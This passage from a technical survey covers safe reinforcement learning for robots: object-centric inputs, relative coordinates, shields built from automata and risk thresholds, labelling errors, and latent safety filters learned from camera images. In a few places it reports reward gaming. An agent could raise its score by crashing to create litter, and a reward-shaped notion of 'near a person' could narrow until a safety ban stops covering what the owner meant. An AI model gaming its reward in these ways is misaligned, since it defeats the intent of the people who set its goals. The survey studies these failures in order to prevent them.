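The lidar doesn't register the bowl unless the designer has provided a ring for its type. A list of objects usually has a fixed set of types too, so the software that fills it in may omit the bowl or assign it to the nearest type. Yi and colleagues' method puts every object it finds into one of a fixed number of appearance clusters, four in the hunting game. If the bowl happens to land in the same cluster as the vases, the rule protects it, but if it lands among the cushions, the robot may drive into it. In an image, and perhaps in a learned slot, the bowl is at least present,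 but a rule about vases gives the agent no reason to treat it as fragile.

The owner could widen the rule to "stay 1 m from every object". This would cover the bowl, but it would also keep the robot away from its charging station and anything it has to pick up. A rule about fragile objects would be closer to what the owner wants, but a person or a model would then have to estimate how fragile an unfamiliar object is.

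A third possibility is to reward the agent for leaving things where they are. Zadaianchuk and colleagues do this for a robot arm that has to move one object after another. Before the current object reaches its goal, part of the reward depends on the *selectivity*:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{distance the target object moved}}{\text{total distance moved by the target and all uninvolved objects}}$$

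The uninvolved objects exclude the arm and anything the agent needs to move the target. If the target moves 0.2 m in a step and the arm knocks the bowl 0.1 m aside, the selectivity is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. If only the target moves, the selectivity is 1. Zadaianchuk and colleagues wanted to stop the arm from undoing its earlier work, but the calculation also protects the bowl, even without a category for bowls. The bowl still has to be listed as an object with a position, and a crack that leaves it in place would not change the selectivity.

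### Absolute and relative coordinates

A list can give positions on the floor plan (*absolute coordinates*) or relative to an object in the scene (*relative coordinates*). The vase at (3, 1) is 2 m to the right of the robot at (1, 1). If both move half a metre to the right, their absolute coordinates become (3.5, 1) and (1.5, 1), but the vase is still 2 m to the right of the robot. A policy that receives absolute coordinates may have to learn how to pass a vase 2 m away separately for each part of the room.

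Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two. They choose one object as the *anchor*, usually the one the agent controls, and subtract its position and velocity from those of every object:

$$\tilde{p}_i = R\,(p_i - p_{\text{anchor}}), \qquad \tilde{v}_i = R\,(v_i - v_{\text{anchor}})$$

R rotates the result so that the anchor always faces the same way; if the anchor has no meaningful heading, R does nothing. Shifting the whole scene by b leaves the policy's input unchanged, because (pᵢ + b) − (p_anchor + b) = pᵢ − p_anchor. Rotating the whole scene also leaves the input unchanged if the anchor has a meaningful heading, because R cancels the rotation.

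Derstroff and colleagues trained agents on 13 Atari games, with five training runs each. Four agents received a list of objects read from the game's memory, one agent for each pairing of a plain network or a transformer with one of the two kinds of coordinates. A fifth learned from pixels. The researchers then tested the agents, without further training, on modified versions of up to ten of the games. They shifted the whole scene, shuffled the list of objects, or altered the game itself, for example by moving the ice floes in *Frostbite* or varying the starting position in *Kangaroo*. In the table, a score of 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to a human player, and the last three columns give the share of performance that each agent lost. All figures are averages over the middle half of the results.

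| Agent | Score | Scene shifted | List shuffled | Game altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.69 | 88% | Not applicable | 7% |
| Plain network, absolute | 0.62 | 44% | 85–93% | 62% |
| Plain network, relative | 0.77 | 5% | 85–93% | 7% |
| Transformer, absolute | 0.54 | 50% | About 0 | 30% |
| Transformer, relative | 1.10 | 1% | About 0 | 4% |

Listing the objects was not enough by itself, since both agents with absolute coordinates scored lower than the one that learned from pixels. Relative coordinates helped both kinds of network, though a few games, such as *Asterix*, account for much of the transformer's larger gain. The small losses under shifting are due to chance in the evaluation, because the inputs are the same by construction. Shuffling ruined the plain network's performance with either kind of coordinates, as expected, because it has separate weights for each place in the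 input.

The altered games come closest to the new layouts a household robot would meet, although some also change the rules or the opponents. In these games, the pixel agent's score dropped no more than that of the plain network with relative coordinates, so an agent doesn't always need a list of objects to cope with such changes. The researchers measured game scores and did not report safety separately. In many of these games, a player who touches an enemy loses a life, so the scores partly reflect how well the agents avoid harm.

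Relative coordinates also omit the anchor's own motion, because its position and velocity relative to itself are always zero. In an empty room, the description therefore omits the robot's speed. Adding a stationary object to the list solves this, because the object appears to move at the same speed in the opposite direction. Similarly, if the owner has forbidden the north-east corner of the room, the agent needs that corner or some other landmark in its list. Derstroff and colleagues note that most of their games contain such landmarks. In *Pong*, relative coordinates did not help their transformer, possibly because it needed its absolute position on the screen, but they say more data is needed to confirm this.

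The choice of anchor also affects performance. In a simple game called *Tag*, the agent had to catch one moving target among five harmless distractors that differed from it only in type. It made 22.4 catches in 500 steps when the anchor was the player, 20.7 when it was the target, 1.4 when it was a fixed landmark, and 0.7 when it was a randomly moving distractor. Absolute coordinates gave 1.8, about as poor as the fixed landmark. For staying away from vases, the robot is a natural anchor. If the robot carries a long ladder, the ladder's tip might be a better one, although the formula allows only one anchor at a time.

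A graph with the distance between every pair of objects needs no anchor and would also be unaffected by shifts, but it grows from 10 pairs for 5 objects to 190 for 20. A transformer could work out the links it needs from relative positions, since subtracting two of them gives the displacement between the objects. Derstroff and colleagues did not test a graph, so there is no evidence here that either works better.

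Derstroff and colleagues tested different numbers of objects in *Tag*. An agent trained with five distractors made about as many catches when tested with none, one or ten. But the distractors were harmless, and ignoring extra harmless objects is easier than avoiding extra dangerous ones. How a network combines its entries may also matter. Derstroff and colleagues' transformer averages them at the end, while Yi and colleagues' network takes the maximum. If each vase had a danger score of 1 when it was too close and 0 otherwise, one close vase out of four would give an average of 0.25, and one out of twenty only 0.05. The maximum would be 1 in both cases. Attention may compensate for this before the averaging, but *Tag* didn't require it to.

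### Objects learned from images

A household robot can't read the positions of vases from a game's memory. It has to find them in camera images, and *object-centric learning* is a way of doing this without labelled examples. An encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into vectors, divides the scene among a fixed number of slots. A decoder then has to redraw the image from the slots. It produces a small picture from each slot k and a mask that gives the slot's share of every pixel, and adds them up:

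$$\text{redrawn image} = \sum_{k} \text{mask}_k \times \text{picture}_k$$

The masks add up to 1 at each pixel. Training reduces the difference between the redrawn image and the original. Slots tend to specialise in separate objects because this makes the image easier to redraw.

*Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) presents STICA, an agent built on this idea. It has five slots and a separate vector for the unchanging background. A *world model* predicts how the slots will change after each action, and the policy learns from these predictions. The policy also estimates how relevant each slot is to its decision and reduces the influence of the less relevant ones.

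Nishimoto and Matsubara tested STICA on eight Safety Gym tasks, using images from the robot's own viewpoint. STICA's average score over three training runs and all eight tasks was 12.38, against 10.20 for DreamerV3, an agent whose world model represents the scene as a whole. STICA did much better at pressing buttons with the point-shaped robot (11.52 against 4.01), but worse at the simplest goal task (13.63 against 19.13). The objects started in random positions in every episode, so the agent met new layouts. It did not meet new types of object, and it was not trained on the easier level of a task and then tested on the harder one.

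Nishimoto and Matsubara counted only reward in these scores, not safety costs, so STICA may have scored higher by driving through more hazard areas. This is a real concern because STICA learns from reward which objects are relevant. A solid obstacle affects the reward by blocking the way, but a flat hazard area does not, so the agent has little reason to keep track of it. In the paper's visualizations, the network that estimates future reward attended almost exclusively to the target, while the network that chooses actions also paid some attention to other objects. Training the agent on safety costs as well as reward might make it track hazards better.

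The slots alone also contributed less than the scores suggest. On the two tasks where Nishimoto and Matsubara removed parts of the system, replacing a whole-scene world model with a slot-based one improved results only marginally, and the largest gain came from the relevance estimates.

*Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests generalisation more directly. Its model takes features from a vision network pretrained on other images, groups them into slots, and divides each slot into properties that stay constant, such as colour and shape, and properties that change, such as position and speed. It also learns which pairs of objects affect each other at each moment. To move a kettle to the stove, for example, the robot must first make its arm interact with the kettle, then make the kettle interact with the stove.

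On household tasks with unseen combinations of attributes, the model succeeded in 79% of attempts in one simulator and 76% in another. The best competing methods reached 70% and 73%, with a lot of variation between runs. On a simpler task with blocks and switches, the model reached 91%, while TD-MPC2, which does not divide the scene into objects, reached 95%. With unseen combinations of objects in the second household simulator, the model's success rate was 70%. It fell to 52% when the researchers made the model treat every object as connected to every other, and to 64% when they removed the division into constant and changing properties. This suggests that a rule about vases would work better if the model represented which objects can affect each other, such as a robot's elbow and a vase behind it. However, the test measured completed tasks and not damage along the way. According to the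 paper, the model's knowledge of interactions also carries over mainly to categories it has seen, so the glass bowl remains a problem.

### When the slots are wrong

The benefits of an object-centric description all depend on identifying the objects correctly, and learned slots can miss, merge or invent them. Missing a vase removes a term from the minimum in the vase rule, so h can only rise, and the robot may come too close. An invented vase can only lower h, which makes the robot too cautious. Merging two vases can be as dangerous as missing one. If they stand 2 m apart and one slot places them both at the midpoint, a robot touching either vase is 1 m from that midpoint, and the rule allows it.

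These errors occur in practice. Yi and colleagues also tried a more complex survival game, in which their object finder missed some kinds of object because they rarely appeared in its training images. Hazards are often rare too. STICA has five slots, so when a scene has more objects than that, it has to merge some or leave some out. When there are fewer, a spare slot picks up something irrelevant, such as the horizon. In a version without the separate background vector, faint traces of objects appeared in the background slot and traces of the background appeared in the others. In the 2025 model, grouping image features into slots tended to make it harder to recover colour and shape, which distinguish a vase from a cushion. The model's separate vector for constant properties largely fixed this.

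A spare slot does little harm if the policy learns to ignore it, as STICA's did with the horizon. A world model can also keep track of an object that is temporarily out of sight. In one of STICA's predicted sequences, a cube left the picture and later reappeared in its own slot. Yi and colleagues give their policy features from the whole image and use the object finder's categories as an additional training signal, so the policy may still notice an object that the finder missed. When they hid a random share of the objects from this process, performance fell as the share grew, but it generally stayed above that of a similar network with no category information. Derstroff and colleagues, by contrast, assumed perfect detection and left the effect of errors to future work. These experiments measured rewards and scores, so they don't establish how many missed vases a safety rule can tolerate.

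A more basic objection is that some hazards aren't objects. Spilled water has no fixed shape, heat spreads through the air without a clear edge, and a forbidden region may be only a line on a map. Safety Gym treats its hazard areas as objects of their own type, which works well for compact areas but less well for a puddle 3 m long. The puddle's ends are 1.5 m from its centre, so a robot that keeps 1 m away from the centre can still stand in the water. Derstroff and colleagues' transformer did not receive the width or height of objects, so its input would have been the same for a puddle and a cup with the same type and position.

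Adding an outline to the entry would fix the puddle, if someone or something can trace it. The designer could also divide the floor into cells, treat each wet cell as a small object, and take the minimum over cells. Yi and colleagues' method is somewhat similar. It divides the image into a grid, looks for at most one object per cell, and treats the background as one more category. Heat fits better on a map with a temperature for every cell, but the robot would need another sensor because a camera doesn't measure temperature. For a home with both vases and wet floors, the designer would probably keep both a list and a map and use the lower of the two margins.

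## How are rules about objects, places and the order of events written and enforced?

A program can check "stay 1 m from every vase" using only distances. The owner of the house may also want the robot to stay off the white rug, which depends on where it is. Keeping away from people while carrying a knife also depends on what the robot is holding, and washing muddy wheels before crossing the carpet depends on what it did earlier. Designers write such rules as shapes on a floor plan, conditions on named properties, or small state machines that track events. In every case, the robot must still use its sensors to recognize rugs, knives and carpets.

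### Boxes, polytopes and excluded regions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) builds geometric rules from a few shapes. A *box* gives each state variable a lowest and a highest value. For a room of 6 m by 5 m with a speed limit of 1 m/s, the box is 0 ≤ x ≤ 6, 0 ≤ y ≤ 5 and 0 ≤ v ≤ 1. A *polytope* has flat sides that may be slanted, each defined by one linear inequality. For example, adding x + y ≤ 9 cuts off the far corner of the room, where a bookcase stands. A rule can require the robot to stay inside a region (*inclusion*) or outside it (*exclusion*).

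These rules combine easily as margins. If the rug covers the area from x = 2 to 3 and y = 2 to 4, the rule "stay in the room and off the rug" has the margin

$$h(s) = \min\{h_{\text{room}}(s),\ -h_{\text{rug}}(s)\}$$

where each function on the right is positive inside its region and negative outside. A robot at (2.5, 1.5) is 1.5 m from the nearest wall and 0.5 m from the rug, so h = 0.5.

An excluded region makes the allowed area harder to work with because a straight line between two allowed points can cross it, as the line from (1, 3) to (4, 3) crosses the rug. In a box or a polytope, the line between two allowed points always stays inside. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore use a simpler polytope inside the allowed area, where a backup controller can hold the robot indefinitely. A safety filter accepts the policy's action only if the backup controller could then return the robot to that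 polytope within a fixed number of steps without breaking a rule. The filter predicts those steps with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates how uncertain its predictions are, because the dynamics are unknown at the start.

### Named properties

A designer who writes a rule about a rug as coordinates has to rewrite it if someone moves the rug. The designer can instead write the rule using named properties. A *labelling function* L assigns to each state the set of named properties that hold in it, such as {on rug} or {holding knife, near person}. A rule about knives can then forbid every state whose label contains both "holding knife" and "near person". A rule about the rug stays the same when the rug moves, because only the states' labels change.

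A rule can also contain variables, as in *first-order logic*. "For every x, if x is a vase, the robot is not near x" covers any number of vases, just as the minimum over distances did. The rule is short because the labelling function handles the difficult classifications, such as how close counts as near and whether a butter knife counts as a knife.

### Rules about order

Suppose water coats the robot's casing and protects it from lava for the rest of the episode. The owner's rule is "do not enter lava before visiting water", and the robot is in a corridor of five cells, numbered from the left:

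```
W  .  .  L  G
```

In cell 3, beside the lava, the robot may move right only if it has already been in the water. Its position is the same whether or not it has, so a filter whose only input is the position can't apply the rule.

A *finite automaton* can supply the missing memory. It has a fixed number of states of its own and changes state according to the label of each cell the robot enters:

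| Automaton state | Enters water | Enters lava | Enters any other cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (water not yet visited) | Wet | Broken | Dry |
| Wet (water visited) | Wet | Wet | Wet |
| Broken (rule broken) | Broken | Broken | Broken |

We now pair the robot's position s with the automaton state q. After each move to a new position s′, the automaton state becomes q′ = Δ(q, L(s′)), where Δ is the table above. The pairs (cell 3, dry) and (cell 3, wet) are different states, so a filter can block a move to the right in one and allow it in the other. Goodall and Belardinelli call the result a product Markov decision process in *RECREG* (2026). The rule about order is now a ban on all pairs that contain "broken", and a designer can treat those pairs like any other set of forbidden states. The pairing increases the number of states, here from 5 to 15.

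This works for every *regular safety property*. A rule is a safety property if every violation is complete after a finite number of steps, and nothing the agent does later can undo it. It is regular if a finite automaton can detect all violations. "Visit the water at some point" is not a safety property, because the agent always has time left to comply, but adding a deadline makes it one. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, where a submarine rescues divers, Goodall and Belardinelli required the agent to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Their automaton needs 31 states, mainly to count the steps. "Never enter lava more often than water" is a safety property but not a regular one, because the automaton would need to count without limit in an episode of unlimited length.

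### Building a shield

A *shield* is a safety filter computed from a model and a formal rule. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software that computes shields for standard training programs. We can follow its steps by hand in the corridor, where the robot can only move left or right. The floor is slippery, so one move in ten goes the opposite way.

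The designer starts with a model of the states, the actions and the probability of each transition. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect the rule, such as the reward at the goal. The designer then labels the water and the lava and states the rule, here that the automaton must never reach "broken".

The software next computes the *risk* of every state-action pair. This is the probability that the rule is ever broken if the agent takes action a now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards:

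$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s')$$

Here p_min(s′) is the lowest achievable probability of breaking the rule from s′. A dry robot is safest if it always moves left. From cell 2 it reaches the water nine times out of ten and slips to cell 3 otherwise, so p₂ = 0.1 p₃. From cell 3 it reaches cell 2 or slips into the lava, so p₃ = 0.9 p₂ + 0.1. Solving the two equations gives p₂ ≈ 0.011 and p₃ ≈ 0.110, and from these we get the risk of each move:

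| Robot | Moving left | Moving right |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 2, dry | 0.011 | 0.099 |
| Cell 3, dry | 0.110 | 0.901 |
| Cell 2 or 3, wet | 0 | 0 |

Finally, the designer chooses a threshold, and the shield blocks every action whose risk exceeds it. With a threshold of 0.05, a dry robot in cell 2 can only move left. In cell 3, both moves exceed the threshold, so the shield allows only the less risky one, which is also to move left. Once the robot is wet, the shield blocks nothing.

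A *pre-shield* removes blocked actions before the agent chooses. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose, then replaces the action if it is blocked. Post-shields work with any learning algorithm, but the agent may credit its own choice with the result of the replacement, which distorts what it learns. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli deal with this by giving every rejected action a value of zero. Rewards in their setting are never negative, so the policy gains nothing by proposing rejected actions.

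Pranger and Könighofer tested pre-shields in an extended version of MiniGrid, a library of grid worlds. In one grid, the agent had to pass lava on tilted tiles, where it slipped sideways with a probability of 0.1. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. They trained agents with a threshold of 0.01, with a threshold of 0.001, and without a shield, five times each. With either threshold, the agents earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent eventually earned reasonable rewards too, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training, so earning reasonable rewards did not mean it was safe.

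In a second grid, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent. Pranger and Könighofer set the threshold to zero and computed the shield as if the opponent always made the move that was worst for the agent. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent. The software has to list every state of the model, so for now it only works for small worlds.

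### Risk that adds up

A threshold on each action does not limit the risk over a whole episode. Suppose the designer of the corridor sets the threshold at 0.1. A dry robot in cell 2 may then move right, towards the goal, because the risk is 0.099. If it reaches cell 3, the shield makes it move left, with a one in ten chance of slipping into the lava. If it returns to cell 2, it may move right again. A robot that does so every time ends up in the lava in 47% of episodes, even though the shield works as designed. The risk of each action is calculated on the assumption that the agent will then act as safely as possible, but this robot keeps moving right whenever the shield allows it.

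In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli divide a total risk allowance equally among the steps. With an allowance of 0.1 and 100 steps, each step gets 0.001. Both moves of a dry robot carry more risk than that, so a backup policy takes over and moves left until the robot is wet. The total risk is then only 0.011, and most of the allowance goes unused. Goodall and Belardinelli consider equal shares generally too cautious. They also describe a running budget that subtracts only the immediate risk of each step.

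In Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the remaining allowance becomes part of the state. They call it the safety level, q. When the agent picks an action, it also assigns a level to each state that may follow, under two conditions:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q(s') \le q(s), \qquad q(s') \ge p_{\min}(s')$$

Suppose the dry robot starts in cell 2 with a level of 0.1. If it moves right, it reaches cell 3 with a probability of 0.9, so it can give cell 3 a level of 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.111, just above the required 0.110. It then moves left, and the 10% chance of lava uses up 0.1 of its level. This leaves about 0.012 for cell 2, too little to move right again with certainty, which would need 0.099. The shield also lets the agent choose between actions at random, so the robot may still pick "right" with a probability of at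 most about 1.5%, which keeps its total risk within 10%.

The calculation must not underestimate the danger. Programs usually compute p_min by repeated passes that start from zero, so the values are too low if the program stops early. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use algorithms that produce an upper bound.

The researchers tested the method on 20 × 20 grids with lava, among other environments, allowing a 1% risk per episode. The shielded agents stayed within the limit during and after training. On the lava grids, they learned much more slowly than unshielded agents because they had to find a way around the lava, while the unshielded agents went straight ahead. Agents trained with Constrained Policy Optimization and another method based on cost limits learned to respect the limit but earned less reward than the shielded agents in every environment. The largest test was a version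 of Pac-Man whose safety model had more than 100,000 states, even without the coins.

Goodall and Belardinelli later compared this method, which they had helped to develop, with the one in *RECREG*. The newer method earned more reward in all four environments, for example 26.3 against 19.0 on a grid with bombs. They attribute this to the older method's much larger set of actions, since its agent has to pick levels as well as moves. Each method fell slightly short of its safety target once, but within the reported margin of error. The newer one reached 0.951 against a target of 0.96, and the older one reached 0.985 against 0.99.

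### When the probabilities are unknown

Designers seldom know exact probabilities, such as the chance that a wheel will slip, so the method in *RECREG* can estimate them by counting what happens after each action. The guarantee then holds only after enough visits to every state-action pair, and halving the tolerated error quadruples the number of visits needed. The method can also learn the risk directly, without a model, but the guarantee then depends on the learning having converged. Both versions assume that danger shows up within a fixed number of steps, so a long one-way track to an unsafe state would cause the same problem as in the steps-to-cost model.

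In small environments, both versions nearly always reached the required safety level, and most of the exceptions were in the larger of these environments. For *Seaquest*, Goodall and Belardinelli combined the method with DreamerV3's world model. The combination earned more reward than the other methods and rarely broke the rules. One rule required the agent to surface only with a diver on board, never run out of oxygen and never be hit. DreamerV3 without a safety mechanism also rarely broke this rule, because the rule largely describes good play. In the combined version, the world model's memory replaces the explicit automaton, so the guarantee also depends on the world model's accuracy.

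### When the robot does not know where it is

All these shields look up the current state. If cells 2 and 3 look the same to the robot, it may be unable to determine which row of the risk table applies. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) tracks the *belief support*, the set of all states the agent could be in. After each action, the new set contains every state the agent could have reached that fits the new observation.

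Suppose the robot in the corridor never slips. It sees no water and could be in cell 2 or cell 3. Moving right from cell 3 would take it into the lava, so the shield blocks that move even if the robot is actually in cell 2. After moving left, the robot is in cell 1 if it sees water and in cell 2 if it doesn't.

This calculation requires a list of the possible transitions but not their probabilities. Without probabilities, the shield can't be set to allow a small risk and has to rule out violations altogether. On the slippery floor, it would reject every action for a dry robot in either cell, because two slips in a row can take even a robot in cell 2 into the lava.

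The number of possible sets of cells also grows very quickly with the size of the grid. An 8 × 8 grid has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Carr and colleagues split such a grid into quadrants and compute a separate shield for each. A quadrant of 16 cells has only 65,535 sets, although each shield must also cover the neighbouring cells that the agent could step into. Carr and colleagues report shields for environments roughly 100 times larger than earlier methods could handle.

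The table compares what the designer must supply for each method and what the method then limits.

| Method | Needed in advance | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Pranger and Könighofer | Labels and transition probabilities | Risk of each action |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Labels and transition probabilities for everything that affects safety | Risk over a whole episode |
| Goodall and Belardinelli, *RECREG* | Labels, automaton and a horizon; also probabilities, if the guarantee must hold from the first step | Risk over a whole episode |
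| Carr and colleagues | All possible transitions, and what the agent can observe in each state | Any violation at all |
| Goodall and Belardinelli, Gaussian process method | Allowed region, backup controller with a polytope it can hold, and limits on noise and disturbances | Risk over a fixed number of steps |

### From pixels to symbols

*Grounding* is the link between a symbol such as "lava" and sensor data. Pranger and Könighofer's software generates the model from the same code that runs the grid environment, so the model's labels are correct by construction. For other environments, the user must write a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. If the observation is a camera image, that function must recognise objects.

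Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, were early to connect object detection with formally proven safety conditions. They trained an object detector on synthetic pictures made by pasting one image of each object onto a background. Separately, they used a theorem prover to show that any controller that obeys certain conditions avoids collisions. During training, a monitor used the detected positions to check each proposed action against these conditions, and replaced unsafe actions with randomly chosen safe ones.

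The proof allows for small errors in position. The robot with weak brakes needed 0.5 m to stop from 1 m/s. If the detector can be wrong by up to 0.1 m, the monitor must require a measured distance of at least 0.6 m, plus the distance the robot travels before the next check.

In four simple simulated environments, the standard algorithm PPO took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions during training, and there were none with the monitor. Rewards were about the same in three environments. In the fourth, where a car had to follow another, the reward was 967 with the monitor and 529 without it. One environment rewarded the agent for clearing up litter, but hitting an obstacle made new litter appear, so an agent could raise its score by crashing. The monitor blocked this too. The detector only had to find objects that mattered for safety, because the policy received the whole image.

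### A valid proof and a wrong label

Hunt and colleagues' safety theorem assumes that the detector finds every relevant object and places it within the permitted error. An obstacle detected 5 cm from its true position can satisfy this assumption, but one misclassified as litter violates it. The shields also depend on correct labels. If the labelling function labels the lava in cell 4 as "floor", the computed risk of every move in the corridor is zero, so the shield allows them all, including the move that takes a dry robot into the lava. The proof is still valid for the corridor as labelled, which contains no lava.

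Rules about order can be especially sensitive to wrong labels. If the detector mistakes a shiny tile for water once, the automaton moves to "wet" and the shield stops protecting the robot for the rest of the episode. With one such mistake in a thousand images, and independent mistakes, the chance of at least one in 500 images is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. If ε is the shield's limit on risk over an episode with correct labels, the actual limit is

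$$\Pr(\text{rule broken}) \le \varepsilon + \Pr(\text{at least one wrong label})$$

Tightening ε from 0.01 to 0.001 would make almost no difference here. Requiring the detector to report water in three consecutive images would help much more if its mistakes were independent, but the same shiny tile may well cause the same mistake every time.

### Learned relations

Even if an agent detects every object perfectly, someone has to define relations such as "near" or "left of", and the right definition can depend on the setting. In the Atari game *Kangaroo*, "left of the ladder" is useful only if it also means "on the same platform", while in *Seaquest* a diver can be to the left at any depth. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent learn these definitions. The agent's policy contains rules such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder". For each relation, a small network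 takes the relative position of two objects and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the relation holds.

The networks learn from the game's reward, but reward alone does not determine what each relation means. Shindo and colleagues point out that nothing in the learning process prevents the agent from swapping "left" and "right". They therefore have a language model write a rough definition of each relation as program code, and penalise the networks for departing from it. The penalty can shrink during training.

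In a version of *Kangaroo* without enemies, agents trained this way scored 3,540 or 3,625, depending on the language model. The score was 3,683 with definitions written by experts, 1,280 when learning without the language model's help, and about 1,000 when using the language model's definitions unchanged. In the full game, the better of the two agents had the highest score (8,155), but it reached the top platform only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 for the experts' definitions.

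Some of the learned relations were wrong. In several cases, "left of the ladder" also responded to a ladder on another platform. "On the ladder" was biased towards the top platform, probably because reaching that platform earns a large reward. Shindo and colleagues took object positions from the game's memory, so faulty detection did not cause these errors.

A similar error could be dangerous in a prohibition. If "near a person" is partly learned from reward, and keeping away from people slows the robot down, the robot will earn more with a narrower meaning of "near". The ban would then permit some of what the owner meant to forbid, even though the written rule had not changed. Shindo and colleagues used their relations to guide play and did not test prohibitions. They froze the learned relations before training on the full game, but reward had already shaped them. For a ban, it would be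 safer to learn the relation from labelled examples alone and freeze it before the robot earns any reward.

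## How can an agent judge safety from images when nobody can write the rule down?

Every rule so far has used something that a designer can name and measure, such as the distance to a vase or whether the robot has already been in water. Some failures are easy to recognise but hard to define this way. Suppose a robot arm has to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. Anyone can see whether there are sweets on the table. But the bag bends, the sweets slide over one another, and the cameras can't see inside. Even if the robot knew where every sweet was, a safety filter would still need to predict where they would go when the arm moved. Banning contact wouldn't work either, because the arm has to touch the bag.

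Reinforcement learning can find safety values for systems that are too large for a grid, if there is a simulator to train in. Wang and colleagues describe filters trained this way that keep a four-legged robot with 36 state variables upright while people pull at it. A realistic simulator for a bag of sweets would be much harder to build. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a *latent safety filter*, which uses a model learned from camera recordings instead of a simulator, and labels added by hand instead of a formula for failure.

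### From recordings to a filter

Nakamura and colleagues first recorded 1,300 short sequences of a robot arm near an open bag of Skittles. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, grasped the bag without a spill in 150, and picked up the bag and spilled sweets on the table in the other 150. Two cameras, one mounted on the arm's wrist, took 15 images per second.

An encoder then turns each image into a latent. The encoder is DINOv2, a vision network already trained on a large collection of other images and kept unchanged here. It divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers.

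The world model learns to predict the next latent from the last three latents and the actions taken. If E is the encoder and ẑ the prediction, training reduces the error

$$\left\| \hat{z}_{t+1} - E(o_{t+1}) \right\|^2$$

where o with subscript t+1 is the image that actually came next. This step needs no labels, because the recordings contain the correct answers. For their simulated tasks, the researchers used a different world model, which learns its own encoder and also has to redraw the image from the latent.

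The lead author then labeled the failures by marking the first frame in each spill recording where sweets were visibly out of the bag. Every later frame counted as a failure and every earlier one as safe. Labeling the whole collection took about two and a half hours, or seven seconds per recording.

A small network, the *failure classifier*, learns from these labels to compute a margin h(z) from a latent, with negative values for failure. The training penalty for one image is

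$$\begin{cases} \max\{0,\ m - h(z)\} & \text{if the image is safe} \\ \max\{0,\ m + h(z)\} & \text{if it shows a failure} \end{cases}$$

With m = 1, a safe image with a margin of 0.4 incurs a penalty of 0.6, and one with a margin of 1 or more incurs none. If m were zero, a network that gave every image a margin of zero would incur no penalty.

The classifier identifies only the failure set, in which sweets are already on the table. To find the unsafe set, the researchers use the same equation for V as in the corridor, with the latent in place of the state and the world model in place of the known dynamics. Two networks learn V and a fallback policy from *imagined* futures, so the robot spills no sweets during this stage. Each future starts from the latent of a recorded image. The policy picks an action, the world model predicts the next latent, the classifier gives it a margin, and the cycle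 repeats. In one simulated task, the researchers stopped each imagined future after 25 steps because longer ones could drift away from anything in the recordings.

While the robot is running, the filter checks each proposed action as in the corridor, but applies V to the latent that the world model predicts. The threshold was 0.3 in the sweets experiment.

### A test with a known answer

Nobody can compute the true unsafe set for a bag of sweets, so Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car, where a grid calculation can find that set. The car drives at 1 m/s, can steer left, right or straight, and must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m. The filter received only pictures of the scene and the car's heading, and its world model learned from 2,000 recordings of random driving. For comparison, Nakamura and colleagues also trained a second filter with the same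 learning method but gave it the car's true state, dynamics and margin.

| | Filter with true state | Filter with images |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states judged safe, as a share of all states | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Safe states judged unsafe, as a share of all states | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Safe starting states from which the fallback policy avoided the obstacle | 246 of 250 | 240 of 250 |

The image-based filter was almost as accurate overall, and its errors were mostly on the cautious side. Its fallback policy was slightly worse at avoiding the obstacle. But this was an easy case for images because the car and the obstacle were clearly visible and the car's speed never changed.

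The researchers also trained a world model on recordings in which the car never turned right. In this case the gap in the data made the filter too cautious. It marked states as unsafe if the car could escape from them only by turning right.

### Blocks and sweets

In the next task, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one recorded sequence, V turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the failure classifier didn't respond until step 28, when they had fallen.

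The arm's task policy had learned from a reward that penalized toppling a block, but it still toppled one in 18 of 50 trials. With the latent safety filter, this fell to 10 of 50, and the arm lifted the green block safely in the other 40. Nakamura and colleagues also tested SQRL with the same world model and classifier. SQRL is an earlier method that estimates the risk of a future violation, much as the safety critic in *Recovery RL* does. With a risk threshold of 0.1, the arm toppled a block in 14 trials. With a threshold of 0.05, it toppled one in 11 and failed to finish the task in 35 others. A difference of a few trials in 50 could be due to chance, but the number of unfinished tasks is too large for chance to explain.

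For the sweets, the researchers deliberately trained a bad task policy. A person showed the arm how to lift the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed, so nothing fell out. With an open bag, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing most of the contents. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, and in three of those runs only one sweet fell out. A good policy spilled a single sweet in 15 runs, with or without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it.

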